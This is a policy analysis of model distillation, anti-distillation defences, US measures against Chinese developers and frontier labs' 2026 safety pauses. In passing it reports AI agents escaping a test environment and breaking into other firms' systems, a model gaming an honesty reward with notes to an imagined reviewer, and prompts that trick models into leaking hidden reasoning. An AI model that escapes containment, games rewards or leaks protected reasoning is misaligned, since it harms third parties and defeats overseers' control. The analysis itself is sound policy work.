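Sellers therefore rely mostly on technical defences, mainly to protect the reasoning trace. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI found the same pattern on cybersecurity tasks. Students therefore learn more from full traces than from summaries for practical engineering work as well as for exam questions, but they can still do well with summaries.

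A seller that shows only summaries of its model's reasoning must also stop attackers from getting the model to repeat the original reasoning. Attackers have asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it out between special tags. Each request includes the conversation so far, so attackers can also rewrite an earlier message and then ask the model to explain the thoughts that followed it.

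Anthropic has blocked that method for some of its newest models. Users with accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history, and older Claude models cannot read the newer models' reasoning. A two-stage classifier (a program that labels requests) catches attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts. OpenAI drops the hidden reasoning whenever a user edits an earlier message. It also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, because a model could leak its reasoning in them.

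Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI tested its defences with six AI attackers. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

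Anthropic's figure is more relevant because it concerns real distillers, but the company can count only the harvesting it detects. OpenAI's figure shows that GPT-6.2 Astra resists the attacks OpenAI thought of. Both companies published within weeks of deploying the defences, so distillers had little time to adapt.

A seller can also alter what a suspected distiller receives, for example by rewording or shortening an explanation so that the answer stays correct but is less useful for training a student model. The American agencies recommend targeted changes of this kind, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. But the agencies say in their advisory that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Wrongly suspected customers have no reason to run these checks and might just get worse answers.

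### What the defences cost

Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is a small share, but agents send many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, an agent that sent 50 requests during a task would have a

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

chance of at least one wrong block. Since 24 September customers have also had to pay for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. Some developers have had to rewrite software that used to edit the conversation history.

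O'Shei objects that hiding reasoning traces weakens oversight. People who run agents for long periods read the traces to see whether an agent has stopped following instructions, and without them a mistake can go on for longer before anyone notices. He concedes that the trace isn't always reliable, but says it's often the first sign of trouble. A leader that hides its traces to gain time for safety work therefore makes its existing models harder for customers to supervise.

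Blocking distillers also loses the seller money, because they pay for the tokens they use. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of their traffic and gave up meaningful revenue. At the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic admits that doing nothing is easier for a seller. It has urged other developers to build similar defences, since distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. The copying rate may therefore depend more on the worst-defended frontier developer than on the best-defended one.

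### What slower copying would do for a leader

Cutting harvested data by 90% wouldn't cut the copying rate by 90%, because additional examples soon add little. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million. So suppose that all frontier developers' defences together halve the copying rate.

In the catch-up equation, the steady gap is $(r-g)/c$. If the copying rate $c$ halves, a six-month lead eventually grows to twelve months, whatever the follower's own rate. The second column of the table shows how long the lead takes to grow halfway, to nine months. The other columns show what happens if the leader instead halts when it is six months ahead, first with the copying rate unchanged and then with it halved on the day of the halt.

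| Follower's own rate | Months until the lead reaches 9 months, if the leader continues | Months to draw level after a halt, copying unchanged | Copying halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

Against a follower whose own rate of progress is 0.5, halving the copying rate gives a halted leader only 1.4 more months. If the leader kept going, the same cut would add six months to its lead, but this would take several years. Distillation defences would therefore help a pause more if they were in place well before it began. They achieve little either way against a follower that makes most of its progress without copying.

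### Government action since April 2026

Just Security's main argument for government action is that private defences leave a distiller free to try again at little risk. On 15 April 2026, Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, the bill concerns foreign adversaries' extraction of the features of closed-source, American-owned models. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved it a week later.

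The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April. It commits the government to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The memorandum itself contains no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, says the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

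Uncertainty about antitrust law also limits coordination among developers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that companies share little about distillation because they aren't sure what information competitors may legally exchange. In 2014, the antitrust authorities resolved a similar concern about cybersecurity by stating that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing. The article recommends the same statement for distillation.

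H.R. 8283 would go further than the memorandum. Within 180 days, the executive branch would have to identify the foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models and the networks that had supplied them with false accounts. It would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The Commerce Department would then decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could freeze their property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at about $35 million up to 2031.

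The bill could also produce some of the missing evidence on how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Just Security expects the required assessment to examine how central distillation is to each developer, and the officials compiling it would have intelligence that outsiders lack.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Sponsors may attach it to the annual defence bill, but both chambers and the president would still have to approve it.

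Meanwhile, the government took smaller steps. In June, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the president told defence officials to work with willing companies on protecting frontier models from theft and replication. In October, Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

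Harrigan's case for the bill undermines the hope that followers would stall if the leader stopped. He thinks China copies by choice, staying six to twelve months behind and spending 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. If the American industry faltered, he says, China could use the money it had saved to speed up and overtake it. Harrigan offers no evidence that Chinese developers are deliberately holding back, and their heavy spending on experiments suggests they are not. But if he is right, a halt is riskier than the amount of copying suggests.

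### Sanctions, talks and Beijing's answer

The sanction commentators propose most often is placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies to which American firms need a licence to export certain goods. Commerce added Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Commerce had not added any company for distillation as of mid-October 2026.

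An article in Just Security proposed a gradual approach in March. The Commerce Department would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A presidential order would then bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and would freeze the assets of individuals and account resellers involved in the distillation campaigns. Full sanctions on the companies would follow only if they kept copying. The threat of the next step is supposed to give them a reason to stop.

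Each step has gaps. Chinese companies on the Entity List have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, and the United States has suspended a rule against this until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Being on the list does not by itself stop Chinese developers from training models in data centres in South-East Asia. Stronger sanctions could lead China to restrict exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few substitutes. They would also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open models.

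If sanctions did cut followers off from chips, they could also slow the followers' own research, which might help a halted leader more than measures against copying alone. In the earlier example, halving a follower's own research rate raised its catch-up time from 8.3 months to 13.2, while halving its copying rate would raise it only to 9.7.

American officials have raised distillation with Beijing several times. The State Department sent a formal message on 24 April and told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Talks in Chengdu that month brought no firm commitments.

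China rejects the accusations. *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, appeared within a week of the White House's accusation. After the American agencies published their advisory in September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Even American developers agree that the technique is legitimate, but this doesn't answer the complaint that Chinese companies used false identities to get the outputs.

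### Fairness and competition

Many critics find American developers' complaints about distillation hypocritical, because those developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* focused mainly on this irony. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies over such unauthorised training.

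The developers' best reply is that it matters how the copier got the material. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. A similar distinction would separate distillers who lied about who they were from customers who paid under their own names. That would support action against fraud, but it doesn't explain why an honest customer shouldn't be allowed to train a rival model on answers it has paid for.

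*Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026) summarises Ben Thompson's proposal for a law that would declare the collection of training data fair use and void terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. In return for legal protection, the leading developers would have to let others learn from their models. Thompson also thinks stopping distillation is nearly impossible. Anthropic's October figures suggest that he was too pessimistic about technical defences, but they don't affect his argument about fairness.

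The proposal could shorten the national lead even if it covered only American companies. Those companies could use frontier outputs to train strong open-weight models, which Chinese developers could then download. Thompson's supporters might reply that American open models could then compete with Chinese ones, but that is a separate aim from gaining time for a slowdown.

A strict ban also mainly restricts the people who obey it. Academics and small Western developers, such as the Allen Institute with Olmo 3, distil stronger models too. They have reputations and legal departments to worry about, while a company that uses 20,000 false accounts ignores the terms it accepts. In July, 235 companies signed an open letter that called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. OpenAI signed later, although its own terms forbid customers to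 distil competing models. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale operations, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

The same concern has shaped criticism of H.R. 8283. The Taiwanese outlet SUN Media (2026) reported that experts think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. A company can rewrite its terms at any time, and so could change whom the government may punish. The critics want the bill to apply only to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and to explicitly protect open-source work and safety research. These changes would weaken a leader's protection only slightly, since the large campaigns involved both fraud and systematic extraction.

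Followers can lawfully avoid all these rules by distilling open-weight models. Anyone may distil R1, regardless of what R1 was trained on. Just Security cites an analysis which found that abilities extracted by a few Chinese developers spread to others through open weights and published methods, and that sanctions on named companies can't easily stop this. But open models gain the closed frontier's newer abilities only after someone copies them or develops them independently.

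That route may also become harder for Western developers to use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported in November that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would affect Chinese developers least, even though they are the followers that American restrictions are meant to slow.

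## What happened to followers when access was withheld

The frontier developers have never all stopped at once, so nobody has seen how followers would respond. But American developers have withheld something from their followers at least three times. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model in 2024. Anthropic kept a whole model off general sale in April 2026. By that autumn, both companies had also made the models they sold much harder to distil. Each time, followers had other sources to learn from, so these episodes show only how they respond to a partial cut-off.

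### OpenAI's hidden reasoning and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Customers could see its answers and a summary of its reasoning, but not the reasoning trace itself. DeepSeek demonstrated an early version of R1 69 days later, on 20 November, and reported scores close to o1-preview's on mathematics contests. It published R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about four months) after o1-preview and 46 days after the full version of o1. R1 and o1 were level on AIME 2024. Open-weight models also lagged by about four months on average in 2026, according to Epoch AI, although followers were copying on a far larger scale by then.

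Later that January, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek may well have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which could have saved it work on writing, general knowledge and following instructions. But R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher, and of the teacher models on the US agencies' list, none released before R1 writes long reasoning traces. DeepSeek had also published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Most likely DeepSeek copied some ordinary answers and worked out the reasoning by itself, in which case hiding the traces delayed it only a little.

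OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably helped DeepSeek more than the withheld reasoning traces would have. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, showed that accuracy rose with more training and longer reasoning, and published several complete traces as examples. This gave any developer with a strong base model and a few hundred chips good reason to try the same approach.

No one knows how long DeepSeek would have taken without this hint. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project in mathematical reasoning called Q*. If that project led to o1, OpenAI was ahead for at least ten months before it released anything, and DeepSeek matched the result about four months after the release. The timing suggests that the hint helped. But DeepSeek also finished a much better base model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. Without that model, reinforcement learning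 might have worked much less well, even with the hint.

### Mythos Preview and the models that matched it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Followers couldn't buy its outputs, but they could still buy older Claude models and other developers' models, and read Anthropic's account of what the new model could do.

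One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, requires a model to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16.

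OpenAI, a peer rival, had a comparable model within about three weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, a test network, in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

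Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received. Scores on several of the tests had also reached the ceiling. Epoch AI estimated that the partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. On those figures, OpenAI was still about four months behind at the usual rate of progress, though the error ranges overlap.

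OpenAI can't have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability by copying the model, because three weeks is too short to train a frontier model on another model's outputs. OpenAI was also making general progress in programming and autonomous work, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of such progress.

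Open-weight developers took much longer.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Result on hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | By 30 April | 23 at most | Level with an early version of Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 55–84 | Level with Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 100 | Less than half the average score of the top American models |
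| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 200 | Level with Claude Mythos 5 |

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already settled whether to restrict Mythos. Tests published the next month suggest that this was premature. AISI found that on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. The British and American testers who found Kimi K3 so far behind also used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in this skill.

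By October, open-weight models could do much more. In a study described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. That month Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI still found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on networks with stronger defences, and Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview. An open-weight developer had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview within 200 days of its announcement, although the comparison is indirect.

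For most of those 200 days, however, Anthropic was selling a closely related model. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside a restricted release of Mythos 5. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the US Commerce Department soon placed both models under export controls and that Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Fable 5 later returned to sale. Followers therefore went at most 63 days without a released model of similar general ability before Fable 5 first appeared, or 23 days if GPT-5.5 counts as a substitute.

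Two months is too short to show whether followers would have stalled. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 137 days after Fable 5, which is about the normal lag behind a released model. The dates are equally consistent with Moonshot depending on Fable 5's outputs and with it progressing steadily by itself. Another follower, the Japanese company Sakana AI, said in June that its system Fugu Ultra could reach Mythos-level performance by switching between publicly available models, according to Axios.

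The limited release gave defenders time. Epoch AI found that recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Heavy spending on the search explains some of the increase, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. But defenders benefited from every month that attackers lacked a similar model, whether or not followers were still improving.

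### Late models at Zhipu and Moonshot

The events of autumn 2026 bear more directly on the reply, because OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to copy models that were already on sale. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Zhipu (Z.AI) had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed that company's work too (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

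The reported delay was small before new chip restrictions became a factor. At that point, Zhipu was aiming to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late. GLM-5.2 had come out in June, so the wait for the next flagship would have grown from roughly five months to six. If the improvement was the same despite the extra month, Zhipu's progress would have slowed by about a sixth. The safeguards account for only part of that slowdown, and developers miss release dates for many other reasons.

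Neither Zhipu nor Moonshot stopped. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had lost easy access to two suppliers but could still get outputs from other leading American models. It began distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes.

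These accounts rest on a few anonymous sources, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. People close to a delayed project may prefer to blame outside restrictions for their own problems. The effect could also grow with time. Zhipu could still train GLM-5.5 on text it had collected before the defences improved, but that text will be less useful for later models that need to be more capable.

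### The rule on overseas data centres

A week before the Reuters report, a new US rule had begun to restrict Chinese developers' access to chips. They had been renting computing power in other countries, which let them use American chips without importing them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

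Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. Data centres that already provide more than this to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

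Based on DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, 750 chips would need about five months to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, but only eight days for the further training that turned it into R1. Small training runs abroad would therefore remain practical under the limit, but training a new base model with 3 trillion parameters would be much harder.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. It expects that losing that access entirely would lengthen the gap between major releases from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. It is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, but one source said the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chinese chips are also scarce. Anthropic cites an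 analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

The rule came too late to explain most of the missed November target, though some data centres may have turned Chinese customers away in advance. Any further delay could come from either restriction, so if GLM-5.5 appears in March, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the wait was due to a lack of chips and how much to a lack of model outputs to copy. Anthropic predicted in May that acting against both chip loopholes and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Such a lead would support the combined policy, but it wouldn't show that followers stall just because they can't copy.

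If Zhipu's data centre keeps its computing power growing and Zhipu still slows as much as Moonshot, the loss of frontier outputs becomes the likelier cause. For now, chips seem to matter more, judging by the reported figures. Moonshot expects its pace to halve if it loses all the computing power it rents overseas, while better safeguards explain a slowdown of at most one-sixth at Zhipu. But Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete loss, and the safeguards blocked only some copying.

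### Why a halt would be different

None of these followers stopped when American developers withheld something. DeepSeek reached o1's level without its traces, and Moonshot reached Mythos 5's level after the usual lag behind a public release. Zhipu and Moonshot slowed down in November, and the slowdown is hard to measure but looks modest so far. In the catch-up equation, a follower that lost all copying and slowed by a sixth would have an own rate of about 0.8. Zhipu's own rate could be lower, because it lost only part of its copying, or higher, if other problems caused the delay. The episode therefore doesn't narrow the earlier range of 0.3 to 0.9 much.

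The leaders also kept developing new models. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before DeepSeek published R1. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Each time a follower caught up with a model, the leader already had a better one. If OpenAI had stopped its research when it released o1, R1 would have ended its lead over DeepSeek in mathematical reasoning.

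If every frontier developer halted, followers would also lose the new announcements that showed them which methods work and the newer models they could buy in place of a withheld one, both of which they still had in these episodes. They would probably slow more than they did here, especially as they neared the level of the last released models. Past that level, they would have to choose and test new directions without a leader's results, and none of these three episodes shows how fast they could do that.

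## What safety work costs a leader, and what leaders did when it slowed them

A developer with a lead of a few months can easily fit in safety work that takes a week, but not work that takes half a year. Developers publish little about how long their safety work takes. They and their critics have said more about how much money and computing power it uses, and those figures can be roughly converted into time.

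### From money to days

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that safety work could raise costs by 2%, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. He puts the yearly budgets of two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself. He expects OpenAI's next big model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

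Alexander also thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If it is worth $T$ months, a developer whose costs rise by a share $x$ loses about

$$T\,\log_{10}(1+x)$$

months. For a 2% rise, that is three to six days. Alexander concedes that each rule might cost 10% instead of 1%, and that ten such rules could tip a close race. Together they would double the cost of training, and the formula gives a loss of 3.6 to 7.2 months, about as long as the whole American lead over China. He worries more about selling advanced chips to China, which he says could cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same formula, a fall from tenfold to twofold would cost 8 to 17 months.

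Alexander wrote before the AI incidents of summer 2026, and testing may no longer be the largest safety expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models while they use tools during training and evaluation. Detectors check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely security breach, they alert staff, who must pause the run unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that work took up half of a developer's computing power, monitoring would raise the total needed by 10% and delay the developer by 15 to 30 days.

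It would lose those days only once. A developer that always spends 10% more stays a few weeks behind where it would have been, but progresses just as fast as before, as long as its chip supply keeps growing at the same rate.

Staff time can also cost more than Alexander allowed for tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026, and most teams had finished by early summer. At an illustrative $1 million a year each, three months of their time would cost about $38 million, which is still tiny beside a training run that costs tens of billions. Anthropic probably gave up more by pausing most new product features while the engineers were away.

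### Work that runs alongside training

How much safety work slows a developer depends mostly on what has to wait for it. Suppose a developer takes four months to train each model and one month to test it. If it trains the next model during the tests, every release comes a month late, and the third model comes out after 13 months instead of 12. If training has to wait for the results, the third model comes out after 15 months, and the delay grows with every model. In the catch-up equation, overlapping tests don't change the leader's speed, but waiting for results cuts it by 20%. A follower whose own rate is 0.8 would eventually erase the lead of a developer that waited.

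In the longest delay on record, OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months for alignment testing before releasing it in March 2023, according to *OpenAI paces the frontier*. More recent delays have been shorter. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* reported that OpenAI postponed the model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. OpenAI released it 24 days later. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. These periods are upper limits on testing time, because companies also finish products and prepare launches while they test. OpenAI had already delayed its open-weight model once, in June, because of a technical breakthrough.

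OpenAI had few close rivals while it held GPT-4 back. The contrast with later delays fits the race models in which a larger lead allows more safety, but a handful of cases can't establish that. Companies have also automated much of their testing since then.

Some safety work interrupts training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and checkers a model trains on) for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A model that learns to cheat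 is also a worse product, so Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to do some of this work.

The table compares these costs with leads of three and six months. It includes pauses of two and six weeks, the lengths OpenAI and Anthropic chose later in 2026. The last row shows what the cost would have been if OpenAI had stopped all development during GPT-4's seven months of testing.

| Safety measure | Time lost | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
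|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 3–6 days | 3–7% | 2–3% |
| Monitoring that adds 10% to all computing costs | 15–30 days | 17–33% | 8–17% |
| Two-week pause in all development | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
| Six-week pause in all development | 42 days | 46% | 23% |
| Seven-month halt | 213 days | 233% | 117% |

These shares assume that rivals keep moving at full speed, which is nearly true over a few weeks, even for rivals that copy the leader. All the measures except the seven-month halt fit within the American lead over China. But one American company leads another by a few weeks at most, so a company acting alone could lose first place by pausing for six weeks.

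In the catch-up equation, a seven-month halt would also use up a four-month lead, which lasts from 4.2 months against a follower with an own rate of 0.9 to 6.9 months against one with an own rate of 0.3. A leader knows roughly when a set of tests will finish, but if it halts until researchers can show that a more capable model is safe, it can't plan the same way, because nobody knows how long that research will take.

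### What companies promised

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that pledge in an August 2026 letter, reproduced by thezvi, in which he told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to keep their commitments. He also cited 2025 pledges by Meta to stop developing a model if it couldn't mitigate the model's critical risks, and by OpenAI to halt development at its own "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards.

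Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge, in February. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

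- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

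Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest in the race models. Cheap copying could weaken the promise about being in the lead. If a follower can match a released model in four months and that counts as "soon", Anthropic might never be far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

In April Anthropic clarified that the policy still lets it pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company kept all its existing protections when it dropped the pledge, though the analysts' initial reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". A post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that such conditional pledges were meant to lead to regulation, and that earlier writing on them generally discussed escape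 clauses.

OpenAI kept its pledge, but its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds, lets it weaken its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended its protections for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

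Cheap copying makes OpenAI's exception more likely to apply. When a follower publishes a strong model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If followers do this a few months after each advance, OpenAI could often have grounds to relax its safety rules, within the limits it set, even if no follower overtakes it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI's pledge faced its first real test that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the incident, might have critical hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause was the first time the company had paused development over safety.

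The table lists the main slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November.

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra projects | Still on hold that day | GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
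| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the announcement |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until its fixes passed further tests | A fresh training run for the model involved |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Training of its next-generation model | At least six weeks | A decision in January on whether to extend the delay |

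OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it less than eight weeks after its finding of 7 August. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on the model but would eventually release it. Before the release, OpenAI gave safety work priority in moving to more secure systems, and some Astra training continued because it already met the new rules.

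So OpenAI only partly did what it had promised. Sanders took the pledge to mean that OpenAI would stop all development, but it stopped only the work it considered insufficiently secure. The company could argue that the new security rules were the safeguards it had promised. But it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rivals have little reason to count on a company's restraint if it can rewrite a pledge just as the pledge takes effect.

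In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision. But two weeks later Anthropic announced a pause that had already lasted several weeks and was mostly over, which suggests that part of its training was on hold when it made that argument.

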